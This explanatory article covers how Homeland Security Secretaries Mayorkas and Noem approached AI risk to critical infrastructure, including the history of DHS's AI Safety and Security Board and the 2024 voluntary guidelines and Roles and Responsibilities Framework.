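# Homeland Security Secretaries Mayorkas and Noem on AI and critical infrastructure

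## The secretary's role in AI policy, and what Mayorkas and Noem said about AI risk

The Secretary of Homeland Security heads the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and is a member of the US president's cabinet. Congress created the department after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It employs roughly a quarter of a million people in agencies that include the Border Patrol, the Coast Guard and the Secret Service. Its duties include protecting critical infrastructure, the systems that supply power, water, transport, communications and other essential services. Artificial intelligence became part of that duty as the companies running these systems began to use AI, and as officials began to worry that attackers would use it too. The two secretaries who have dealt with the subject for any length of time are Alejandro Mayorkas, under President Biden, and Kristi Noem, under President Trump.

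Congress defined critical infrastructure in 2001 as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The federal government sorts them into 16 sectors: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defense industry, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government facilities, health care, information technology, nuclear facilities, transportation, and water. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress set up inside DHS in 2018, coordinates federal work across all 16, though other departments lead in some.

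Most of this infrastructure is in private hands because private companies built much of it and still run it. CISA has put the private share at "a vast majority", while the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) says only that the private sector owns and operates much of it. A secretary can therefore seldom order a power company to test its AI tools more carefully. DHS has some binding powers, such as those over airlines and pipelines, but its work across the 16 sectors rests on voluntary partnership. Companies decide whether to take part, pay the up-front cost of better security, and report break-ins that may embarrass them or expose them to lawsuits.

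Even state governments can decline DHS requests, and some did when it asked them to nominate their most important assets for a national list, citing the cost and their lack of expertise. The list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, and CISA and others told government auditors that it was of little use. Federal partnerships have done better elsewhere, and the Congressional Research Service calls the overall assessments mixed. A secretary's influence over AI in infrastructure therefore comes mainly from speaking in public, convening advisers, publishing guidance and directing CISA's staff.

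In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, President Biden instructed DHS to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board (the Board) to advise the secretary and the operators of critical infrastructure. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

### Who held the office, and when

The Senate confirmed Mayorkas on 2 February 2021, and he served from that day until 20 January 2025. Benjamine Huffman, a career official, then ran the department as acting secretary for five days, during which DHS dismissed the Board's members. The Senate confirmed Noem, until then governor of South Dakota, on 25 January 2025, and she took the oath that day. The Secret Service (2025) marked 5 May as her hundredth day in office.

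Trump announced on 5 March 2026 that he would replace Noem with Markwayne Mullin, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, as Zeale News (2026) reported. The announcement came amid criticism of immigration agents' tactics in Minneapolis. According to CBS News (2026), the Senate confirmed Mullin 54 to 45 on 23 March, and he took the oath the next day.

### Mayorkas: a useful technology that could fail

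Mayorkas made his main public statements on AI in 2024, mostly while presenting work that his department had just finished. In April he announced the Board's membership. The journalist Chris Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman, Jensen Huang, and more join the federal AI safety board*, quotes his warning that a "failure to deploy AI in a safe and secure and responsible manner" in critical infrastructure "can be devastating". This warning is about how operators deploy the technology, so it applies even when nobody attacks them. For example, a grid operator has a problem if its forecasting software badly misjudges demand.

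Three days later, when DHS published its first safety guidelines for infrastructure operators, Mayorkas named more risks. He said in a release that AI could leave infrastructure "vulnerable in new ways to critical failures, physical attacks, and cyber attacks" (Department of Homeland Security, 2024). He also called the technology transformative and presented the risks as manageable. In a statement quoted in Industrial Cyber's *US DHS establishes AI Safety and Security Board*, he said best practices and "studied, concrete actions" could reduce the "real risks". On a call with reporters, covered in The Record's *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder*, he applied the concern to all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, from defense to food and agriculture.

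Mayorkas made his most distinctive argument on 7 May 2024 at the RSA Conference, a large annual cybersecurity industry meeting in San Francisco. He said members of the Board, which had met for the first time the day before, had made the case that the effects of AI on civil rights and civil liberties were "part and parcel of safety", according to GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’*. On his reading, safety covers more than reliability and resistance to intruders, so an AI system in a hospital or bank that runs without a fault but treats some patients or customers unfairly has still failed a safety test. He did not spell out how an operator should weigh civil rights and liberties against security when they conflict, for example when closer monitoring of a network would catch more intruders but also collect more personal data.

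In the same appearance, Mayorkas said he wanted people to look at DHS in five years and be amazed at how it was using AI. He hoped this would change the perception of government as "slothful and labyrinthian". On 14 November 2024, he released the department's voluntary framework on AI in critical infrastructure and described AI as an opportunity the country should seize while limiting the harm it might do.

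Mayorkas published his fullest advice on the subject about two months before he left office, so he had little time to promote it as secretary. Trump had already won the election and announced that he would nominate Noem. FedScoop reported that Mayorkas told reporters the transition team had not yet arrived at the department and that his staff were carrying out the sitting president's policies.

### Noem: a short record centered on adversaries

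Noem's public record on AI risk is very small, consisting mainly of one brief answer to a question about AI at the same San Francisco conference on 29 April 2025. She said that government could not be "the answer to everybody's problems". She added that "we can put some boundaries there", but that there had to be enough flexibility to stay ahead of "those who would use it against us as weapons". CyberScoop's *DHS Secretary Noem* (2025), which printed the answer, took her to mean that government should provide guardrails and let innovation continue.

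That is a fair reading, but she did not say what the boundaries would be, whom they would bind, or whether she meant laws, technical standards or something looser. She also said that day that "we need to reduce regulation" while still building guardrails that would not stifle innovation. This may elaborate on her answer, but SC Media's *At RSAC, Kristi Noem calls to rein in CISA* (2025) reports it as part of a discussion of cybersecurity in general, so it is weaker evidence of her view of AI.

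Noem said little about AI in her other major statements on threats to infrastructure. At her confirmation hearing on 17 January 2025, she told senators that foreign adversaries and criminals were constantly attacking systems "from energy grids to financial institutions". In answer to a question, she said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American infrastructure, aimed to gain enough control to shut down a water plant or a utility. Her opening statement, recorded in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Nomination of Hon. Kristi Noem* (2025), promised "cutting edge" technology for defense but did not mention AI.

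Four months later she submitted written testimony to the same committee on *The Department of Homeland Security's Budget Request for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). She wrote that the threat in cyberspace was changing "by the nanosecond" and that hackers linked to China had broken into communications, energy, transportation and water organizations. She again did not mention AI in the testimony, which ran eight pages.

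Members of Congress raised AI risk with Noem in person. On 11 December 2025 Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security, opened a hearing by citing what he called the first cyberattack that AI had conducted mainly on its own, a few weeks earlier. In Rev's transcript, *Homeland Security Hearing 12/11/25* (2025), Noem soon afterwards described a "perilous landscape" for critical infrastructure, which she attributed largely to cyberattacks. She did not address Garbarino's point about AI in that passage. She may have said more about AI in exchanges with members during long hearings or in written replies to senators, so a few prepared texts are not enough to conclude that she had no view.

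Noem's department used AI even though she was silent about its risks. Law enforcement was the most common purpose in the department's list of AI uses for 2025, and immigration and border agencies relied heavily on facial recognition, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Mayorkas had hoped that people would notice how DHS used AI. Under Noem they noticed its use in law enforcement, where his point about civil rights applies with some force.

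### Secure products and government purchasing

Noem said much more about ordinary software at the 2025 conference, but press accounts of those remarks conflict. She was discussing "secure by design", the principle that manufacturers should build security into a product from the start instead of leaving customers to add it later. CISA began campaigning for the principle in April 2023 and invited companies to sign a voluntary pledge in May 2024.

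Cybersecurity Dive described Noem's remarks as a "surprising endorsement" of this Biden-era initiative. Biometric Update's *US cybersecurity at a crossroads as Trump admin rewrites federal cyber policy* (2025) reported nearly the opposite, that she dismissed it as well-meaning but toothless and little more than a social media slogan. Infosecurity Magazine's *DHS Head Accuses CISA of Acting Like “the Ministry of Truth”* (2025) best reconciles the two accounts. It reported that Noem appeared to criticize CISA's campaign as close to a social media awareness exercise, then insisted that the administration took the principle very seriously and would do more to enforce it.

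Both outlets that report Noem's criticism paraphrase it. The remarks that they and others quote directly all support secure by design. She said DHS would use its buying power to "demand that we have secure products" and would stop paying extra for protection that vendors should have included from the start. The evidence suggests that she supported secure by design as a standard for products but probably thought little of how CISA promoted it.

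Noem instead proposed putting pressure on companies through purchasing. A company that fails a buyer's security requirement loses the sale, whereas it can ignore a signed pledge without losing anything. MeriTalk (2025) reported that DHS would also recommend secure products to state and local governments, in line with the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing. The recommendations would not bind the states, and DHS's own contracts would affect a private water company only indirectly, if vendors improved the products they sell to everyone.

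This could matter for AI, since infrastructure operators mostly buy their AI tools from outside vendors, but Noem did not make that connection in the quoted remarks. There was also some doubt about who would do the work. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, two senior advisers who had helped lead the secure by design effort, had resigned from CISA the week before. Nextgov's *‘Just wait’ to see how CISA reforms play out* (2025) said it was "not entirely clear" how her demand would play out.

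### Where the two secretaries differed

Mayorkas and Noem differed less on who should set limits for AI than the change of administration might suggest. In these statements, neither asked for binding rules on how operators use it. Mayorkas wanted government to bring companies, academics and civil rights leaders together to work out common guidelines, and he hoped the Board would help bring other countries' approaches into line. Noem accepted "some boundaries", but she told the conference, "I rarely find the best answers inside government", according to SC Media. She also told that audience that most innovation could happen at state level. Her purchasing plan was in one respect more forceful than Mayorkas's guidelines, because it did not depend on a vendor's goodwill.

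They differed more over the source of the danger. Mayorkas's remarks cover accidents, attacks and unfair treatment, and in the statements above he named no hostile country. Noem spoke of China repeatedly. She told the conference that attackers could now take control of infrastructure and shut it down "in ways that would cripple this country", as KTVU's *Homeland Security secretary seeks private industry partnerships on cybersecurity* reported. Her one answer on AI likewise treated the technology as a weapon that others could use. She did not discuss civil rights in connection with AI, or Mayorkas's first concern, that an American operator might cause a serious failure with its own badly chosen or badly tested system.

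Mayorkas spoke broadly about AI risk but never said which uses of AI in which sectors worried him most, or how likely he thought a serious failure was. An operator with a limited budget would have learned little from his speeches about where to begin. Noem was more concrete about the threat, but her examples were hacking campaigns, and she did not explain how AI had changed them.

Both also relied on companies being willing to talk to the government, and Noem's department had made that harder. On 13 March 2025 DHS ended the arrangements that had let officials and companies discuss infrastructure threats in confidence since 2006. Noem said at the conference that the main body involved, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, would return in a form that would "bring more people to the table". In March 2026, the month Mullin succeeded her, the Congressional Research Service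 reported that a replacement was still under consideration.

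## The AI Safety and Security Board, from creation to termination

The Board was Mayorkas's main attempt to bring together AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil rights groups to talk with the government. He announced its members on 26 April 2024, six months after President Biden ordered him to create it. The Board legally existed for less than eleven months and had members for less than nine.

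### Legal design

DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, sets out the board's rules. Mayorkas relied on both Biden's Executive Order 14110 and section 871 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which allows the Homeland Security secretary to set up advisory committees. Section 871 mattered later because a new president could revoke Biden's order but not an act of Congress.

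The Board's duties were "solely advisory in nature". Members could give the secretary information, advice and recommendations on how to use AI in infrastructure, but they could not issue rules or order a company to do anything. DHS asked for advice that was "specific, actionable, timely, and strategic".

The secretary held most of the power. He chaired the Board, picked its vice chair and appointed up to 35 members. He had no vote, but he or a successor could remove members at any time without giving a reason. Members served two-year terms, which he could renew twice. The Board would also expire after two years unless the secretary extended it.

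DHS appointed every board member as a "representative member", someone who speaks for an organization or sector. When an agency wants an outsider's independent judgment, it usually appoints that person as a special government employee, and federal conflict-of-interest law bars them from working on matters that affect their own finances. Representatives face no such bar, so the chief executive of an AI company could advise on guidance for AI companies without breaking any rule, since the purpose of the appointment was to speak for the company.

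Mayorkas also exempted the Board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), as section 871 permits. FACA normally requires an advisory committee to announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available. DHS gave one reason for the exemption, "the sensitive nature of the subject matter involved". This concern has some merit, because a pipeline company is unlikely to describe its weak points in public. But FACA already lets agencies close sessions on sensitive matters, and the full exemption meant that DHS did not have to disclose even the dates and agendas of meetings.

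Most public knowledge of the Board's discussions comes from Mayorkas's summaries to reporters and conference audiences. Members' published remarks are mostly supportive quotations in DHS press releases. Outsiders cannot tell who disagreed with whom, which proposals the members rejected, or how often DHS declined their advice.

### Members and meetings

SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) reproduced the original list of 22 members from the department's announcement. The list is broken down below.

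| Background | Members in April 2024 |
|---|---|
| Technology companies (10) | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (NVIDIA), Arvind Krishna (IBM), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Shantanu Narayen (Adobe), Sundar Pichai (Alphabet), Chuck Robbins (Cisco), Adam Selipsky (Amazon Web Services), Lisa Su (AMD) |
| Other companies (3) | Ed Bastian (Delta Air Lines), Vicki Hollub (Occidental Petroleum), Kathy Warden (Northrop Grumman) |
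| Civil rights and civil liberties groups (3) | Alexandra Reeve Givens (Center for Democracy and Technology), Damon Hewitt (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law), Maya Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights) |
| Researchers (3) | Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford University), Nicol Turner Lee (Brookings Institution) |
| Public officials (3) | Bruce Harrell (mayor of Seattle), Wes Moore (governor of Maryland), Arati Prabhakar (White House science adviser) |

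By November 2024 the Board had 23 members. The member list in DHS's *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the voluntary guidance on which the Board advised, adds Marc Benioff of Salesforce and has Matt Garman in place of Selipsky at Amazon Web Services. Members were unpaid. Matthew Ferraro, an adviser to Mayorkas on AI and cybersecurity, served as executive director, according to IAPP's *Matthew Ferraro*.

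The Board was meant to help the people who run essential services, but few of them were members. Delta and Occidental represented air travel and oil, and the technology companies belong to a critical sector of their own. No member ran a hospital, a bank or a power company. Harrell came closest to representing water and electricity, because Seattle's city government owns both utilities. Small operators, which have the least money and staff for testing AI tools, had no representative.

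The Board first met on 6 May 2024. In The Record's *Mayorkas*, the secretary said members discussed how AI affects the security of infrastructure and how DHS's own use of AI affects civil rights. Several members warned about the "potential perpetuation of implicit bias", meaning that AI may repeat prejudices its makers never noticed. The members also began planning how to protect against malicious and unintended uses of AI.

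Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure* also reported three practical problems that members identified at the meeting: organizations had no common approach to deploying AI, physical security was flawed, and companies were reluctant to share information within their own industries. DHS had hoped the Board would ease the last problem by serving as a forum where AI companies and operators could exchange information about risks.

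DHS planned quarterly meetings, so the Board was due to meet again around August and November. Press reports clearly document only the first meeting, and the FACA exemption meant that DHS did not have to announce any others. The members kept working, advising on the Framework and endorsing it before its release on 14 November, but it is uncertain whether they did this in meetings or by commenting on drafts.

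### The critics and Mayorkas's reasons

Reporters immediately noticed how many members came from big business. "Corporate executives dominate", the Associated Press wrote in a report carried by SecurityWeek. Of the 22 original members, 13 were chief executives of large companies, and each of the two later personnel changes added another. An article excerpted in HITB's *Critics question tech-heavy lineup of new Homeland Security AI safety board* raised the separate concern that the members might never agree on what they were guarding against, because "AI" covers so many kinds of software.

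The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made the most hostile criticism of the board in an op-ed for The Wall Street Journal. It complained that none of the 22 members represented a startup and argued that the large companies wanted regulation for selfish reasons. Complying with safety rules costs a small firm proportionally more than a large one. The cost is proportionally highest in open-source development, where volunteers, academics and small companies build on models that anyone may download. The firm argued that large companies can praise and benefit from open models, then rely on regulation to stop any that become a competitive threat. It compared this with Microsoft's attacks on the security of the free operating system Linux in the 1990s.

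The complaint about startups was accurate, but the rest of the op-ed overreached. The firm claimed that every AI company on the Board publicly favored stronger regulation of AI models, but of the three executives it quoted as evidence, only Altman was a member. It also said the smallest organization on the Board was worth about $1 billion, which can be true only if nonprofits are excluded. IBM, which had a seat, had launched an alliance with Meta in December 2023 to promote open AI development. a16z also had a stake in the argument because its investment business depends on startups.

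Joseph Thacker, an engineer and security researcher at the software security company AppOmni, had a similar worry, though he was more favorable to the Board. He thought it could educate officials about AI and improve coordination, and he wanted it to write a practical security standard for companies. But in ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation*, he said there was "a large conflict of interest" in seating companies that sell closed models, whose inner workings they keep private. Such companies have a reason to advise against open models on safety grounds, whether or not those grounds are good, because the advice would help their sales.

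Mayorkas defended his choice of Board members mainly by pointing to their expertise. He told reporters that it was "very important to bring key developers of this extraordinarily powerful tool" onto the Board, given their experience and their influence over how the technology would develop. FedScoop's *DHS launches safety and security board focused on AI and critical infrastructure* reports that he personally took part in the selection and had "no hesitation" about Altman, whom reporters had asked about specifically. In November, according to Miliard's *DHS intros framework for AI safety and security, in healthcare and elsewhere*, he said he had wanted leaders who together represented every part of the "ecosystem" through which AI reaches infrastructure.

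These are good reasons to include AI developers on the Board. DHS could not have written useful advice about advanced models without the people who build them, and the civil rights leaders and researchers gave the Board some members with no product to sell. But these reasons do not address Thacker's concern that the companies, whose knowledge he never disputed, would use it in their own interest. The usual remedies for that are disclosure, independent members and open meetings. Independent members were a minority on the Board, and its legal design left out the conflict-of-interest rules and the open meetings.

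Mayorkas's reason for leaving out social media companies is the weakest of those he gave. He called social media "a discrete line of endeavor" that was not at the center of the Board's work. Social media is not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and that would justify excluding Meta if it ran only social networks. But Meta was also a leading developer of AI models, so it had a strong claim to a seat under his own test of including "key developers". Excluding it also left the Board without the best-known corporate producer of open models, since Meta published its Llama models for others to download and modify.

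Mayorkas gave no comparable reason for the absence of startups. The rules allowed 35 members and he appointed 22, which left 13 seats that could have gone to a small AI company, an open-source developer or a rural water utility. The only seat he is known to have added went to Salesforce, another very large software company.

The Board did not bring about the outcome that a16z feared. Its one known product, the Framework, was voluntary, and Mayorkas recommended it partly by arguing that wide adoption "could ward off precipitous regulation", according to Defense One's *DHS releases guidance for AI in critical infrastructure* (2024). That remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies eager for regulation had captured the Board. It is compatible with the opposite suspicion, that companies helped to write mild guidance that might spare them from regulation.

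### Dismissal in January, termination in March

When Mayorkas presented the Framework in November 2024, the Board's future depended on the next administration. "I certainly hope it persists," he said of the Board on a call that Miliard covered, adding that he could not speak for his successors. He was more confident that the Framework would last.

The Board lost its members on 20 January 2025, the day the new administration took office. Huffman, as acting secretary, sent a memorandum that immediately ended all current memberships on DHS advisory committees. In the letter, which Reuters reporter Raphael Satter saw, Huffman linked the dismissals to a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and to prioritizing national security in DHS's activities. He told members they were "welcome to reapply". Noem was not yet secretary, so accounts that say she fired the Board's members are mistaken.

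Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 the same day, which removed the instruction to have a Board. DHS evidently did not think this abolished the Board, since the department terminated it seven weeks later. In between, the Board had no members, though Noem could have appointed new ones under section 871.

Gary Peters of Michigan, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, urged Noem to reinstate the dismissed advisory committee members or appoint others quickly. In a letter of 29 January, which he alone signed, he accepted that every president has a right to his own advisers but called the mass dismissal "brash and shortsighted" because no qualified replacements were ready. He pointed out that Congress had required many of the committees by law. His main example of harm was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which lost its members while investigating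 Salt Typhoon, a large hack of telecommunications companies. He argued that the removals would benefit China, Russia and Iran.

Peters did not discuss AI in his letter. He mentioned the AI Safety and Security Board only in an annex listing active committees, where he gave its origin as Executive Order 14110, which had by then been revoked. The letter is therefore good evidence of opposition to the general purge, but little evidence of how much anyone in Congress valued this Board.

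On 19 February Trump signed Executive Order 14217, on reducing the federal bureaucracy. He told his senior assistants for national security, economic policy and domestic policy to send him, within 30 days, a list of further government bodies and advisory committees that he should end as unnecessary. DHS then terminated the Board in the secretary's name through its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), which was dated 10 March, published on 13 March and effective from 7 March. Noem had been secretary for about six weeks by then.

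DHS terminated seven other bodies along with the board: the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), the Data Privacy and Integrity Advisory Committee, the Homeland Security Science and Technology Advisory Committee, the Cyber Investigations Advisory Board, the Public-Private Analytic Exchange Program, and councils for universities and for tribal governments. DHS gave a single finding for all eight, that termination was "in the best interest of the Department". *Noem moves to disband current structure for coordinating with critical infrastructure partners* (Friedman, 2025) quoted a department statement that CIPAC was one of eight committees that had each "fulfilled its purpose".

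None of these grounds concerned AI. DHS did not argue that the Board had given bad advice, that its members had conflicts of interest, or that operators no longer needed help with AI. The claim that the Board had fulfilled its purpose is hard to accept without more explanation, because Mayorkas had set it up to advise on a fast-changing technology for at least two years, and the Board had produced one document.

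DHS said it was terminating all eight bodies under FACA and section 871, but Mayorkas had exempted the Board from FACA ten months earlier. Michael Miron, the DHS official responsible for advisory committees, signed both notices. DHS most likely used one standard text for all eight bodies, even though their legal positions differed. The error probably had no practical effect, because section 871 alone gave Noem enough authority.

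Huffman did not say what any committee cost, which weakens the administration's case about misuse of resources. The Board's members were unpaid, so its expenses would have been mostly staff time and perhaps travel. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* reported that an Agriculture Department committee on fruit and vegetables spent $81,000 in its last full year, mostly on flying members to Washington. A saving of that order is trivial for a department of DHS's size. The administration had a better argument available, which Peters conceded, that a new president may choose his own advisers. But that argument supports replacing the Board's members, and DHS abolished the Board itself.

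The Board's termination was also part of a wider cut to advisory committees. Bloomberg Law counted about 160 that the administration eliminated across the government in 2025, compared with an average of 39 a year since 1997. Agencies had recommended keeping almost a third of the 160. DHS treated the Board the same way as panels on unrelated subjects, so its termination is weak evidence of hostility to AI safety itself.

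### What came back

DHS refilled at least one committee, the Homeland Security Advisory Council, which advises the secretary on the department's work in general. Its new members included Rudy Giuliani, the former New York mayor, and Mark Levin, a conservative radio host. Marc Andreessen, a founder of the firm that had attacked the AI Board, lost his seat in the January purge and then got it back. Bloomberg Law found that about a dozen other DHS panels still had no members in late October 2025.

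CIPAC took longer to return, although its closure alarmed industry far more than the Board's did. It was a forum for confidential talks between companies and officials and, like the Board, had worked outside FACA's rules on openness. Experts told Axios that ending it could weaken intelligence sharing (*Cyber council's demise shakes public-private sector trust*, 2025). CISA seems to have wanted the arrangement back almost immediately. On 14 March 2025, the day after the notice appeared, its staff told industry partners that they planned to "get the same authorities through some other name", according to a source quoted in Friedman's *CISA considers options to rework critical infrastructure partnership structure* (2025).

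Noem responded to the complaints at the San Francisco conference in April. She said the press had covered the changes to advisory councils and other initiatives "as a bad thing", and she encouraged her audience to "just wait" for reforms that would be "much more responsive", Nextgov reported. DHS did not establish a successor until 1 July 2026, more than three months after she left office. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) noted that government and industry had by then gone more than a year without a formal framework for coordination.

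The successor is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience–Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. It consists of sector, cross-sector, regional and industry councils that advise the secretary through CISA's director, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026). Like the AI Board, it was established under section 871 and has an initial term of two years.

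Its councils could discuss AI, since they cover infrastructure security in general, but they are otherwise a poor match for the Board. DHS did not present AI as a central purpose. Smart Cities Dive described the members as operators, government officials and organizations with direct responsibility for cybersecurity and infrastructure security. That membership has far more room for the utilities and hospitals that the Board lacked, but no obvious place for civil rights groups or academic researchers.

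In 2026 the White House turned to evaluating advanced AI models. An executive order described by the Federation of American Scientists directs national security officials to build classified tests of what these models can do in cyberattacks. The government asks developers of the most capable models for access up to 30 days before the first outside partners receive them. In August it reviewed a voluntary evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but did not publish it. In Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology. Mayorkas's Board had also met in private, but DHS published the Board's guidance.

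This work may stop a dangerous model from reaching attackers, which would protect infrastructure too. It does not cover how a water utility should choose an AI tool, test it or notice when it fails. No federal body is known to have taken over the Board's task of bringing developers, operators and civil rights groups together to advise on those decisions.

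## The 2024 guidance on AI in critical infrastructure

DHS published two sets of advice on AI in critical infrastructure while Mayorkas was secretary. The safety and security guidelines of 29 April 2024 were addressed to owners and operators, although some of the advice also applied to AI vendors. The *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (the Framework), published on 14 November, gives separate advice to companies that supply operators with AI and computing power, to civil society groups and to government bodies. Both documents are voluntary, and both are much more detailed than Mayorkas's speeches.

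### The April 2024 guidelines

CISA led the work on the guidelines, according to a DHS release (2024). Each infrastructure sector has a lead federal agency, such as the Department of Energy for energy. These agencies and some independent regulators assessed the risks of AI in their sectors, and CISA then analyzed the assessments together. It identified three kinds of risk, which Reed describes in *Inside the DHS’s AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure*.

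In attacks using AI, an attacker uses AI to plan, automate or enlarge an assault, for example by generating convincing messages that trick a utility's staff into giving up their passwords. Attacks on AI systems target the AI tools that infrastructure depends on. An intruder might disguise his activity just enough to evade the software monitoring the network. Failures of design and implementation can occur without an attacker. For example, a tool that forecasts electricity demand may work well in ordinary winters but fail in a record freeze, a weakness engineers call brittleness. Hogan Lovells' *DHS issues AI security and safety guidelines for critical infrastructure* also lists irregular maintenance, statistical bias, and relying on AI too much or too little among these failures.

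These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Stronger cyber defenses help protect a utility from attackers who use AI, even if the utility uses none itself, but they don't fix a forecasting tool that its developer tested poorly.

DHS based its advice on the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. The framework groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing means setting up policies and an organization that prioritizes safety and security. Mapping means listing every current or proposed use of AI and the risks each poses in its setting. Measuring means finding repeatable tests for errors and vulnerabilities and continuing to run them. Managing means spending money and staff time on the risks that the mapping and testing have exposed.

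A water utility that followed this advice might discover that it uses AI to answer billing questions, find leaks and adjust chemical doses. Only a mistake in dosing could quickly make people ill, so the utility should test that tool first and most thoroughly. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), similarly contrasts a bank, where a faulty model might cause an unneeded fraud alert, with a utility, where it might cut off power or water. DHS itself called the risks "highly contextual" and told operators to account for their own circumstances. This is sensible, but it leaves most of the analysis to each operator.

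The guidelines took a narrower view of safety than Mayorkas did eight days later, when he told the RSA Conference that safety included civil rights. DHS used NIST's definition, reproduced in Industrial Cyber's *Mitigating AI Risk*, under which a safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. The guidelines treated bias as a defect that might disrupt operations.

A more practical weakness was that DHS left the many operators that buy their AI from vendors to arrange who would do what, although it said that some of the guidelines applied to vendors as well. It told operators to find out where they depended on vendors and to "share and delineate mitigation responsibilities accordingly", in a passage that the security company Duo quoted. A small water company has little power to make a large software vendor accept such responsibilities.

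### What the Framework added

The Framework was partly a response to that problem. According to the Homeland Security Digital Library page *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, the AI Safety and Security Board had found that organizations throughout the AI supply chain needed clear guidance. DHS used the same three categories of risk as in its April guidance and divided the work of reducing those risks among five groups. It also sorted the work into five areas: securing environments, designing models and systems responsibly, governing data, deploying AI safely, and monitoring its performance and impact.

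The table draws on summaries published by three law firms. Baker McKenzie set out the recommendations by group and area, Alston & Bird identified those that go beyond ordinary security practice, and Morrison Foerster compared the Framework with other rules.

| Group | Examples | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and compute providers | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure | Vet hardware and software suppliers; control access to systems and buildings; keep customers' data confidential and available; watch for anomalous activity; give customers a clear way to report harmful activity |
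| AI developers | OpenAI, Anthropic | Test for dangerous capabilities, bias and ways the system could fail; build in security from the start; respect privacy; give customers enough information to judge the risks; support independent assessment of higher-risk models |
| Owners and operators | Power companies, hospitals | Evaluate each use of AI; buy responsibly; keep people involved in consequential decisions; train staff; plan for AI incidents; retest systems; tell the public how AI affects services |
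| Civil society | Universities, nonprofits, labor unions | Help to write standards; do research; educate policymakers and the public; propose safeguards for rights and privacy |
| Public sector | Federal, state and local agencies | Respond to emergencies; advance standards through law; fund research; use AI to improve services; avoid discriminatory uses |

DHS's November framework was new in that it gave each kind of supplier its own list of responsibilities. Morrison Foerster called it the first AI framework specific to American critical infrastructure, but that description fits the April guidelines at least as well.

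DHS went furthest in its advice to developers, recommending that they adopt and follow a strategy for finding capabilities that could affect infrastructure in high-risk settings. Alston & Bird's summary lists capabilities related to autonomous activity, the physical and life sciences, and cybersecurity. For example, a developer might test whether its model can, without human help, find and exploit a flaw in the software that controls a pump. If it can, the developer could restrict access to the model or delay its release.

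DHS also asked developers to support independent assessments of models that present heightened risks to infrastructure and consumers. Outside assessors are valuable because a developer has a commercial reason to judge its own product safe. But a company could "support" an assessment without paying for it, publishing it or acting on it. DHS recommended labeling AI-generated content only where this is "technically feasible and commercially reasonable", which leaves a good deal to the developer's judgment.

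DHS and the Board ranked possible harms on four levels. The lowest is damage to a single asset, such as when a badly designed tool interrupts service to one town. The next two are harm to a whole sector and harm that spreads across several sectors. The highest level, "nationally significant" risk, covers widespread effects on safety or rights and substantial help in making weapons, including nuclear and biological ones.

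The Framework mentions rights, which brings it closer than the April guidelines to Mayorkas's broad idea of safety. The civil rights leaders on the Board may have influenced this, although DHS was also building on the White House's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The ranking is less helpful for setting a budget. Baker McKenzie describes it as based on the scale and severity of harm, but a sensible budget also depends on how likely each harm is.

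### An illustration: a tool to balance the grid

To see how the guidance divides the work, suppose a power company buys an AI tool that predicts demand and recommends how much each generator should produce. Supply and demand on a grid must match almost exactly at every moment, so a bad recommendation could damage equipment or cause a blackout. A software vendor built the tool on another company's general AI model and runs it in a cloud provider's data center. DHS defined AI developers as those who "develop, train, and/or enable access to" models or applications, so both the vendor and the model's maker count as developers.

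Before anyone switches the tool on, the cloud provider should check its own suppliers and systems and arrange backup capacity with the customer. The model's maker should test the model for dangerous capabilities. The vendor should test the finished tool in normal conditions and many others, such as a heat wave or a broken sensor, and tell the power company what it found. Repeated tests are important because the same general model can give different answers to the same question. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that Energy Department researchers have warned about such random variation in energy applications.

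The power company should decide whether the benefits justify the risks, write security requirements into the contract, and train its engineers to question the tool and run the grid without it. It should also decide which recommendations need an engineer's approval. Universities and consumer groups can help develop testing standards. Public agencies should clarify what the law requires and prepare for an outage.

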